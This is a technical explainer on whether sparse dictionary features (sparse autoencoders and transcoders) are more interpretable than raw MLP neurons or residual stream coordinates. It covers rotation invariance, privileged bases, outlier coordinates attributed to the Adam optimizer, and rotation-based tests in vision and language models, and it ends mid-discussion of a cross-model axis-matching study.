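# Sparse dictionary features compared with raw neurons in MLP hidden layers and in the residual stream

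## Neurons, the residual stream and learned dictionaries

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output, in terms of the intermediate numbers it computes, called activations. In a large language model, each layer computes a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of activations for every token (a word or a piece of one). Explaining a computation requires choosing units to describe it in. The simplest choice is to use the model's own coordinates, taking the numbers one at a time and seeing which texts make each of them large. The alternative, which much of the field has taken up since 2023, is to train a second network that rewrites the vector as a handful of active "features" from a large learned dictionary. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are the two main kinds of dictionary.

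Dictionaries take compute to train and only approximate the model, so it matters whether their features are easier to interpret than the coordinates they replace. That may well depend on where in the model one looks.

### One token's path through a transformer block

A transformer is a stack of blocks, and each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer). The description that most later work builds on comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model starts with an embedding vector for the token. The first attention layer adds a vector to it, the first MLP adds another, the second block does the same, and so on up to the top, where the model reads its prediction of the next token off the total. The running sum is the residual stream. It does no processing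 of its own, and all layers communicate through it. If $x$ is one token's residual stream at the entrance to a block, then

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention output}, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Attention is the only step that brings in information from other tokens. The MLP works on each token's vector separately. (Both layers normalize the vector before they read it. Apart from one scaling factor that varies with the input, this step folds into the neighbouring weight matrices, and the formulas here leave it out.)

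Inside a plain MLP there are three steps. A matrix maps the MLP input to a wider vector, a nonlinear function $\phi$ acts on each entry of that vector separately, and a second matrix, the down-projection, maps the result back to the width of the residual stream:

$$h = \phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,h + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The function $\phi$ might be ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, or a smoother variant. The vector $h$ is the MLP hidden layer, and $m$ is the MLP output, which the block adds to the residual stream. An MLP neuron is one coordinate of $h$. Neuron $i$ computes $h_i = \phi(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x + b_i)$ and adds $h_i$ times its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the output. So each neuron has a read direction and a write direction, both vectors of the residual stream's width.

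The MLP hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, which makes the stream a narrow channel. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. The stream has to carry everything that passes between these two groups of neurons.

Most current models use a gated MLP instead. Noam Shazeer brought gated variants into transformers in 2020. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted the one named SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts, while Google's Gemma models use a close cousin, GeGLU, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). In SwiGLU two matrices read the input, and the layer multiplies their results entry by entry ($\odot$):

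$$h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h,$$

where $\text{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. A neuron is still one coordinate of $h$, but it now has two reading directions and one writing direction.

A gated neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, because its "up" factor can take either sign, whereas a ReLU neuron is never negative. The two signs may go with quite different texts, so Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count each gated neuron as two features, one per sign. When the gate reading $g$ is large and positive, Swish hardly changes it, so the neuron's value is close to $gu$, where $u$ is the up reading. Since $gu = \tfrac14[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2]$, large positive values come from inputs along the sum of the two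 reading vectors, and large negative values from inputs along their difference. Each of the two features therefore has approximately a single reading direction, like a plain neuron.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Language models have many polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small one-layer model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from knowing that it is active.

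The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this when trained on sparse features, meaning features that are rarely present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, represented by unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another. If only feature 1 is present, with strength $t$, reading along its own direction gives $t$ and reading along each of the other two gives $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so all three readings are then correct. The scheme fails when several features are present together. If all three are present at equal strength, their vectors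 cancel, and the result is the same as if none were present. This seldom happens with rare features, so the network gains capacity with little error. Superposition is a bigger problem for researchers, because no choice of two axes could give each of the three features its own axis.

Polysemantic axes can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features that lie on two axes and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both axes now respond to both features because they no longer line up with them, although the features are still at right angles and no information is lost. Training can also favour polysemantic neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it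 fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions, and there are more of them than axes, then the natural thing to do is to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $v$ from some place in the model, turns it into a much longer list $f$ of mostly zeros, and rebuilds $v$ from that list. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used,

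$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f$ is a dictionary feature. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction, which decides when the feature fires, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction, which it writes into the reconstruction. Training minimizes

$$\|v - \hat v\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1 .$$

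The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that adds up the sizes of all feature activations and pushes most of them to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. When there are more dictionary features than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of features could reconstruct the same vector, and the penalty selects one with few active features. Some newer dictionaries replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of units active on a token.

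This loss rewards rebuilding vectors from few parts, whether or not those parts make sense to people. The hope that they will rests on the superposition hypothesis being roughly true. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether a model is in some fundamental sense made of such features or whether they are a convenient description after the fact.

A transcoder has nearly the same shape but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to imitate a whole MLP. It reads the MLP input $x$ and predicts the MLP output:

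$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\text{loss} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1 .$$

An SAE describes a vector that the model has already computed, while a transcoder replaces the computation. Both have the same formulas as a plain ReLU MLP, but they are much wider and have few units active at a time. Conversely, Shabalin and Piotrowski treat an ordinary MLP as a narrow transcoder, without separate training, by keeping only its $k$ strongest neurons on each token and silencing the others.

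### Where a dictionary attaches

The same SAE recipe works on any vector in the model, and a dictionary's location determines which native coordinates it competes with.

| Location | Width | Native axes | What the dictionary does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer | typically 4 × the residual stream | neurons | an SAE rebuilds $h$ |
| MLP output | same as the residual stream | output coordinates, with no nonlinearity of their own | an SAE rebuilds $m$ |
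| Residual stream | same | residual coordinates | an SAE rebuilds the running sum |
| MLP input to MLP output | same at both ends | neurons lie in between | a transcoder predicts $m$ from the MLP input |

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the MLP hidden layer, in a model with 512 neurons. Later "MLP SAEs" are typically trained on the MLP output, after the down-projection has mixed the neurons together, as Dunefsky and colleagues note. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAEs that Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compare with feed-forward neurons are all trained on the MLP output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used existing SAEs for the MLP output, attention output and residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, but had none for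 the hidden layer.

A single paper can also have good reasons to switch locations between experiments, and a summary such as "transcoders against SAEs" omits the switch. When Dunefsky and colleagues had features rated by eye, they compared the transcoder with an SAE on MLP *inputs*, so that both sets of encoder directions would be in the same space. They used SAEs on MLP *outputs* when they measured sparsity and accuracy.

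### Privileged bases, and what "neuron" means

The MLP hidden layer has a privileged basis, which Elhage and colleagues (2021) define as one where some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with the coordinate axes. In the hidden layer, that aspect is the function $\phi$, which acts on each coordinate separately and so makes the neuron axes different from any rotated set of axes. On their account, the only other vectors in a transformer with a privileged basis are tokens and attention patterns. The residual stream and the MLP output lack one because layers read from and write to the stream only through matrices, which could absorb any rotation of it without changing the model's behaviour. In trained models, however, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that residual coordinates do have some special significance, and tentatively attributes this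 to Adam, a standard training algorithm. A privileged basis does not guarantee that neurons are interpretable. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes it as a minimal condition for asking whether an axis is interpretable at all, and the neuron that fires on both HTTP requests and Korean text belongs to a privileged basis.

The same team generally reserve the word "neuron" for axes of a privileged basis, but usage in the field is looser. Arora and colleagues apply the term "neuron basis" to MLP outputs and the residual stream as well as the hidden layer. Ye and colleagues use "neuron activations" for the MLP's output after the down-projection. Bricken and colleagues at one point call the autoencoder's units neurons. Two papers can therefore both report that dictionary features beat "neurons" when they have compared them with different things. From here on, "neuron" alone always means one coordinate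 of the MLP hidden layer. One native axis of the residual stream is a "residual coordinate", whatever the paper calls it, and one unit of an SAE or a transcoder is a "dictionary feature".

The question is whether dictionaries add more interpretability where no privileged basis exists. In theory, residual stream coordinates have no reason to be individually meaningful, whereas MLP neurons have some reason to be, even if many are polysemantic. One might therefore guess that replacing the coordinates with SAE features gains more than replacing the neurons. The gain is the dictionary's interpretability score minus that of a stated baseline at the same location, and choosing the baseline is a large part of the difficulty.

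## What theory predicts and what a fair comparison must measure

Theory suggests that sparse dictionary features should improve on raw coordinates more in the residual stream than in the MLP hidden layer. The residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour or the quality of the best possible dictionary, but the rotation destroys any meaning the individual coordinates had. The nonlinearity in the MLP hidden layer rules out such rotations there.

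### Rotating the residual stream

Let $R$ be a rotation matrix of the residual stream's width, so that $R^\top R = I$ and $R$ preserves lengths and angles. To turn every residual vector $x$ into $Rx$ without changing anything else, multiply each matrix that reads from the stream by $R^\top$ on the right, and each matrix or bias that writes to it by $R$ on the left. In a plain MLP this gives

$$h' = \phi(W_{\text{in}}R^\top R\,x + b_{\text{in}}) = h, \qquad m' = R\,W_{\text{out}}\,h + R\,b_{\text{out}} = R\,m .$$

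The two rotations cancel before the nonlinearity, so every neuron keeps its original value. The block then adds $Rm$ to $Rx$, which gives $R(x+m)$, the original sum rotated. Attention layers also read and write through matrices, so the same argument applies to them. The embedding is rotated like the other matrices that write to the residual stream, and the final prediction matrix like those that read from it. The rotated model therefore gives the same output for every input. *SliceGPT* (2024), which compresses language models by deleting rows and columns of their weight matrices, relies on this invariance and states it as a theorem.

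After the rotation, each residual coordinate is a weighted mix of all the old ones. If $R$ is random, each new coordinate is a random direction in the old stream. So there are infinitely many versions of the same model, one per rotation, and nearly all of them have coordinates with no particular meaning. If the trained version's coordinates are meaningful, the reason must lie in training, probably in the Adam optimizer.

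Normalization complicates this slightly. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. This depends only on the vector's length, so normalizing and rotating can happen in either order. The learned gains that follow, one per coordinate, do depend on the axes, but they can be folded into the next matrix before the rotation. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. *KroQuant* (2026) tested several normalizers with a random 64-dimensional rotation. RMSNorm commuted with it up to floating-point error, while LayerNorm was off by amounts of order 1. However, subtracting the average is a matrix multiplication, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that neighbouring linear layers can absorb it, which leaves an RMSNorm model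 that can be rotated. One exception is a normalizer with unequal gains between a layer's output and the stream, because no matrix follows it before the addition to absorb the gains.

The invariance also holds in practice. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that has a single shared gain, then rotated its weights at random. On average, the rotations raised the test loss from its baseline of about 3.02 nats, but by much less than the loss varies between training runs with different random seeds.

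### Why the hidden layer is different

Rotating the neurons before $\phi$ and rotating back afterward generally gives a different result from applying $\phi$ alone. For example, if two neurons have values $(1, -1)$ before a ReLU, the ReLU gives $(1, 0)$. Rotating by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative entry, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. A model with rotated neurons therefore computes a different function. The only length-preserving changes of axes that give the same result whether applied before or after a ReLU are reorderings of the neurons, and after a reordering each axis is still a single neuron.

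Gated MLPs have the same obstacle. *PrismQuant* (2026) rotates activations before rounding them to fewer bits. It builds its residual stream rotation entirely into the weights, which adds no computation when the model runs. For the hidden layer, it must apply a separate rotation after the gate on every forward pass and undo it in the down-projection. The model's weights can't produce $h$ in rotated axes, although one can always describe $h$ that way.

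### What a rotation does to a dictionary

Suppose an SAE has learned to rebuild vectors $v$, and the vectors then all rotate to $Rv$. Rotate the SAE with them:

$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}R^\top, \qquad W_{\text{dec}}' = R\,W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b_{\text{dec}}' = R\,b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b_{\text{enc}}' = b_{\text{enc}} .$$

The new feature activations are

$$f' = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}R^\top(Rv - R\,b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) = f,$$

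and the new reconstruction is $R\hat v$. The reconstruction error is $\|Rv - R\hat v\|^2 = \|v-\hat v\|^2$, because $R$ preserves lengths, and the sparsity penalty $\|f\|_1$ is the same because $f$ is. So for every dictionary of the original vectors there is one for the rotated vectors with the same loss, whose features fire on the same tokens with the same strength. In particular, the best dictionary is exactly as good as before. The argument also covers top-k SAEs, and it covers transcoders, whose input and output both have the residual stream's width. (An actual training run may come out slightly differently in the two cases, since optimizers such as Adam treat each parameter separately.)

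Rotating the features themselves does matter. A feature vector $(1, 0)$ has a sparsity penalty of 1. Rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about $(0.71, 0.71)$, with a penalty of 1.41 and two active features instead of one. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses this effect to distinguish sparse dictionaries from principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance. The loss of principal component analysis stays the same when its learned directions rotate among themselves, so it can't identify individual features. The same rotation would generally destroy the sparsity in a sparse dictionary.

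The native axes are not protected in this way. A rotation preserves all the information in the activations, but examining one axis at a time may no longer find it. A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained on activations, can compensate for the rotation if it uses all coordinates, because its weights can rotate too, but a probe limited to a few coordinates cannot in general. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that a probe using all coordinates can compensate when the inputs are the features of a linear autoencoder, and the one-line proof works for any vector.

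If activations have fairly interpretable axes, rotating them at random lowers the native axes' score but leaves the best dictionary's score unchanged. The gain from using a dictionary therefore rises by exactly the amount that the native axes' score falls. The residual stream should resemble the rotated activations in this respect, and the hidden layer the original ones, so the gain should be larger in the residual stream.

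### Superposition in both places

This argument's weak point is that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't force them to. If superposition is strong enough in the hidden layer, neurons may be bad units as well, and a dictionary would then add a lot in both the hidden layer and the residual stream.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues found both outcomes when they trained a small network with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 input features. The exact solution uses two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, so it would need 200 neurons. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic. The nonlinearity therefore aligned features with neurons only when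 features were common, and many features in language are rare.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in real models too. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, they trained probes restricted to a few neurons on seven models from Pythia, a family of open research models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In an early layer, they found three neurons that respond to the phrase "social security", but each also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three activations still separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. A dictionary feature that computed this sum would be a clear improvement on any of the three neurons. In the middle layers, by contrast, they found apparently monosemantic neurons for broad contexts such as French text or Go code. The gain from a dictionary in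 the hidden layer therefore probably depends a lot on depth, so a comparison between locations should use the same layers for both.

Gurnee and colleagues also distinguish superposition in the residual stream from superposition in MLP neurons. The residual stream stores features that earlier layers computed. The interference between two stored features is just the dot product of their directions, which can be small for a great many directions at once. Neurons have to compute new features, and their nonlinearities add interference that is larger and less well understood. Storing features also seems to take less width than computing them. Shi and colleagues describe such a result for certain families of sparse true-or-false tasks. A network of fixed depth that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. Since the residual stream is also narrower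 than the MLP hidden layer, one might expect it to hold more features per dimension.

More crowding in the residual stream could push the comparison either way. It should make residual coordinates worse units, which raises the gain from using a dictionary, but heavily overlapping directions are also harder for a dictionary to separate, which lowers the gain. The rotation argument holds dictionary quality fixed, but in a real model the two locations contain different vectors, so their dictionaries may not be equally good. The predicted difference also disappears if nearly all neurons are as polysemantic as random directions would be. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much better neurons are than arbitrary axes, which is measurable.

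### Added interpretability and the contrast

Let $D$ be the interpretability score of dictionary features at a location and $B$ the score of a stated baseline. The added interpretability is

$$G(\text{location}) = D(\text{location}) - B(\text{location}),$$

and the quantity in question is the contrast

$$\Delta = G(\text{residual}) - G(\text{hidden}).$$

Theory predicts that $\Delta$ is positive when the baseline is each location's native axes. The scores below are invented to illustrate how much $\Delta$ depends on this choice of baseline.

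| Invented scores | Dictionary | Native axes | Gain over native axes | Gain over MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Residual stream | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Contrast | | | **0.25** | **0** |

Against residual coordinates, the dictionary adds 0.45 in the residual stream, and the contrast is 0.25. If MLP neurons are the baseline in both places, the contrast is 0. The reason is that a shared baseline cancels:

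$$(D_{\text{residual}} - B) - (D_{\text{hidden}} - B) = D_{\text{residual}} - D_{\text{hidden}} .$$

Comparing an SAE on the residual stream with plain neurons is a comparison of two dictionaries, and it no longer measures the quality of the native axes. It may tell a researcher which to use as units of analysis, but it can't test the rotation argument. The choice of neuron baseline also matters with real data. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work on circuits had used MLP output coordinates as its "neuron" baseline, and when they switched to the hidden layer, the circuits they needed were about 100 times smaller.

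A contrast also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dictionary raises the score from 0.80 to 0.95 in the hidden layer and from 0.35 to 0.55 in the residual stream. The contrast is 0.05 in favour of the residual stream. But the dictionary removes 75% of the distance to a perfect score in the hidden layer and only 31% in the residual stream, which favours the hidden layer. A small contrast between two locations with very different baselines is therefore weak evidence either way.

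### The cells of a full test

A full test needs four scores from the same model, at the same depth, on the same text and with the same scoring method:

- neurons in the hidden layer
- dictionary features trained on the hidden layer
- residual coordinates
- dictionary features trained on the residual stream

An SAE on the MLP output doesn't fill the second cell, since it competes with the output's coordinates and not with the neurons, so the comparison by Arora and colleagues covers only three of the four. A transcoder is a partial substitute. It replaces the computation that the neurons do, so neurons are its natural baseline, but its training never uses the hidden layer's activations. (Many of its features turn out to match single neurons anyway, according to Shabalin and Piotrowski.)

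Random directions at both locations are worth adding, because they show where a contrast comes from. Write $A$ for the score of the native axes minus the score of random directions at the same location, and $D^*$ for the dictionary's score minus that same random score. Then

$$\Delta = \big(D^*_{\text{residual}} - D^*_{\text{hidden}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{hidden}} - A_{\text{residual}}\big).$$

The rotation argument concerns the second bracket and implies that $A_{\text{residual}}$ should be near zero and that $A_{\text{hidden}}$ can be positive. If random directions scored 0.35 at both locations in the invented example, the first bracket would be zero and the whole contrast of 0.25 would come from the neurons scoring higher than random directions. A positive contrast from the first bracket would need another explanation, such as a better-trained dictionary for the residual stream.

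### Confounds

Even with every cell filled, the units differ in ways that have nothing to do with which directions they represent.

The most obvious confounder is the number of units. A residual stream might have 4,096 coordinates and its dictionary 262,144 features. If a benchmark looks for the single best unit for each concept, the dictionary has 64 times as many chances to find a match. If the scores were pure noise from a normal distribution, the best of 4,096 would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of 262,144 about 4.6. The hidden layer has a similar advantage over the residual stream, because it typically has four times as many native axes. Averaging over randomly chosen units avoids the problem, but then a dictionary's many rare features count as much as the few that contribute most to its reconstructions.

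L0 matters because a unit that is active on nearly every token is hard to describe, regardless of its direction. Dictionary features are designed to be inactive on most tokens, while neurons with smooth nonlinearities are rarely at exactly zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski's top-k rule for neurons, with $k$ around 50, addresses this difference, but it suits neurons better than residual coordinates. If a residual vector's entries resembled independent draws from a normal distribution, as they should with randomly oriented axes, the largest 50 of 4,096 would account for only about a tenth of its squared length. Matching L0 would then discard most of the vector. Since an unmatched comparison would set dense units against sparse ones, it seems best to report results both with and without matching.

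Dictionary features are never negative, but gated neurons and residual coordinates can take either sign. The sign convention is arbitrary, since negating a gated neuron's "up" weights and its down-projection column leaves the model unchanged. Scoring such a unit by absolute value merges two possible features into one and makes the unit look more polysemantic than necessary. Scoring each sign separately avoids this for neurons, and residual coordinates and random directions should be split the same way.

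How well neurons compare with dictionary features can depend on which activations the examples come from. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that fires on many unrelated phrases. Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who saw only those would have thought it responded to one German word stem. Many neurons in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights, and their top examples would mislead in the same way. When Shabalin and Piotrowski scored neurons on only their strongest activations, the neurons did about as well as transcoder features, but they did noticeably worse with examples from the whole range. A study that samples only the top activations will therefore tend to understate what dictionaries add in the hidden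 layer, and so overstate the contrast with the residual stream unless such sampling helps residual coordinates just as much.

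## Rotation tests of whether native axes are special

The predicted contrast holds only if residual coordinates are hardly better than random directions and neurons are clearly better. Researchers can check either condition without training a dictionary by randomly rotating a layer's activations and measuring how much the scores of individual axes drop. If the score measures interpretability, this drop is the quantity $A$ defined above.

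### Vision networks with and without a ReLU

The dispute began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the images $x$ that maximize $\phi(x)\cdot e_i$, where $\phi(x)$ is a layer's activation vector and $e_i$ is the axis of unit $i$. They then repeated the search with a random direction $v$ in place of $e_i$. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. They compared a few rows of top images by eye, and in both networks the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. They concluded that the native axes are no better than random ones for inspecting a layer.

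Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a count. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the regions labelled for each concept. They divided the area of overlap by the total area the two covered together. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio was above 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts it detected. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, which has 256 units, a random rotation reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less.

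The rotated layer was about as useful to the network. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained AlexNet's upper layers on rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation. They also offer a good explanation for the earlier result. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked consistent, but the direction matched the concept less well over the whole dataset than the best single unit did. Top activations can therefore mislead, and random directions in BERT, an early language model, can look interpretable in a similar way.

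AlexNet applies a ReLU to each unit, so these tests concern a layer that resembles the MLP hidden layer. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) come closer to comparing such a layer with the residual stream. An ordinary ResNet-50, an image classifier with a residual stream, applies a ReLU to the running sum after each block, which gives the stream a privileged basis. They compared it with a version trained without this ReLU and with ConvNeXt, a newer network that also lacks one there. Using the dissection score, they found that rotation lowered the number of interpretable units in the ordinary ResNet-50, left it level in the modified version and raised it in ConvNeXt.

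This is what the theory predicts, although the comparison isn't entirely clean. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so rotation had less to destroy. (That wouldn't explain the rise in ConvNeXt.)

### Outlier coordinates in language models

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. The residual stream has no element-wise nonlinearity, so one would expect it to behave like the modified ResNet-50, but such outliers are very unlikely if the axes are arbitrary. A feature of strength 1 that points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions contributes only about $1/\sqrt d$ to each coordinate, which is 0.028 when $d = 1{,}280$, so even a very strong feature would be spread thinly across the coordinates.

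Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic investigated whether the residual stream's native axes are special in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream 1,280 wide. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

A threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also wanted a measure without one. They chose kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's residual vector, with entries $x_i$ and mean $\bar x$, it is

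$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\tfrac1d\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\tfrac1d\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2}.$$

If the axes are arbitrary, each feature has a random direction. The entries of a random direction in many dimensions behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, up to scale. A residual vector is a sum of such directions, and sums of normal variables are normal, so its entries should also look normal, with a kurtosis of 3. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured the kurtosis, averaged over many tokens. It was far above 3 in the residual stream and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

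A kurtosis above 3 is therefore good evidence of a privileged basis. A value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features aligned with the axes would also give 3 if their strengths were normally distributed. They think this is unlikely, since features are probably sparse.

A few coordinates can produce high kurtosis. Suppose that 1,279 entries are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and one more entry is 20. The kurtosis is then about 74, even though all but one of the coordinates are arbitrary. High kurtosis therefore shows that some axes are special, but not whether a typical residual coordinate is more interpretable than a random direction.

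### The case against Adam

LayerNorm doesn't appear to be what makes these axes special, even though it isn't fully rotation-invariant. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model with a rotatable version of RMSNorm instead. It performed as well as the original, and its activations had tails that were as heavy or slightly heavier.

Another candidate was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If so, rotating the trained model should hurt its performance, but as described earlier, it hardly did. Precision could still matter during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. One model used the same rotation for all layers, and the other used a separate rotation for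 each read and write. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, so transformers don't need special residual axes to train well.

In both of these models, the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the shared-rotation model, the heavy tails reappeared when the activations were rotated back into the axes that the layers' weights use. In the model with separate rotations, the same step produced only small tails, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore appear in the axes in which the weights are stored, and they become large only when all layers use the same axes.

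This suggests that the optimizer is the cause. Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient of each weight and a running average $v_i$ of its square, and changes the weight by an amount proportional to $m_i/\sqrt{v_i}$. Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(3, 4)$. Plain gradient descent moves in that direction. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size and moves in the direction $(1, 1)$. If we had chosen axes in which the same gradient is $(5, 0)$, Adam would have moved along the gradient. So Adam's path through training depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of gradient descent. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah inferred Adam's role by ruling out other causes, but they didn't train a model without it, so they called their conclusion provisional.

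In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent, it stayed near 0 throughout, even though they trained that model for about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

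This is strong evidence, but it comes from one very small model, and the two runs differ in more than their treatment of axes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) has a closer comparison at 130 million parameters that includes SOAP, an optimizer that does roughly what Adam does but in rotated axes. Adam produced outlier coordinates and SOAP largely avoided them, regardless of batch size. AdaFactor, which also scales weights in their native axes, behaved like Adam. So the cause seems to be coordinate-by-coordinate scaling in general, of which Adam is the most common form.

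Outlier coordinates might also matter for dictionaries. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that SAE features align with them, but give no numbers.

### Matching coordinates across twelve models

The experiments so far measure how large the coordinates are, but for interpretability it matters more which inputs they respond to. If a coordinate's responses were an accident of one training run, we would not expect another model to have a similar coordinate. Earlier work had already tested this in vision networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers trained from different random seeds and found that their native axes matched better than rotated ones, even between different architectures and training sets. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one small image classifier to the late layers of another by only reordering and rescaling the units. Accuracy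 fell by less than 10 points at all but one layer.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran the test on language models, using the residual stream after each block. They had 12 models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba (which isn't a transformer), two of Llama 3.2, and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. The largest has 3 billion parameters.

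The procedure takes a source $X$, whose columns are the residual coordinates' responses to a set of texts, and a target $Y$. The target might be another model's coordinates, brain recordings or a linguistic label. For each target column $j$, it picks the source coordinate with the strongest correlation $\rho$, positive or negative, on training texts:

$$i^*(j) = \arg\max_i \left|\rho\big(X_i^{\text{train}},\, Y_j^{\text{train}}\big)\right| .$$

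The score is the average correlation of these pairs on held-out texts, with the sign taken from training. Several targets may share one source coordinate. De Varda and colleagues then rotate $X$ and repeat the procedure, including the matching. The rotated version has the same number of axes to choose from, so the number of units gives the native axes no advantage.

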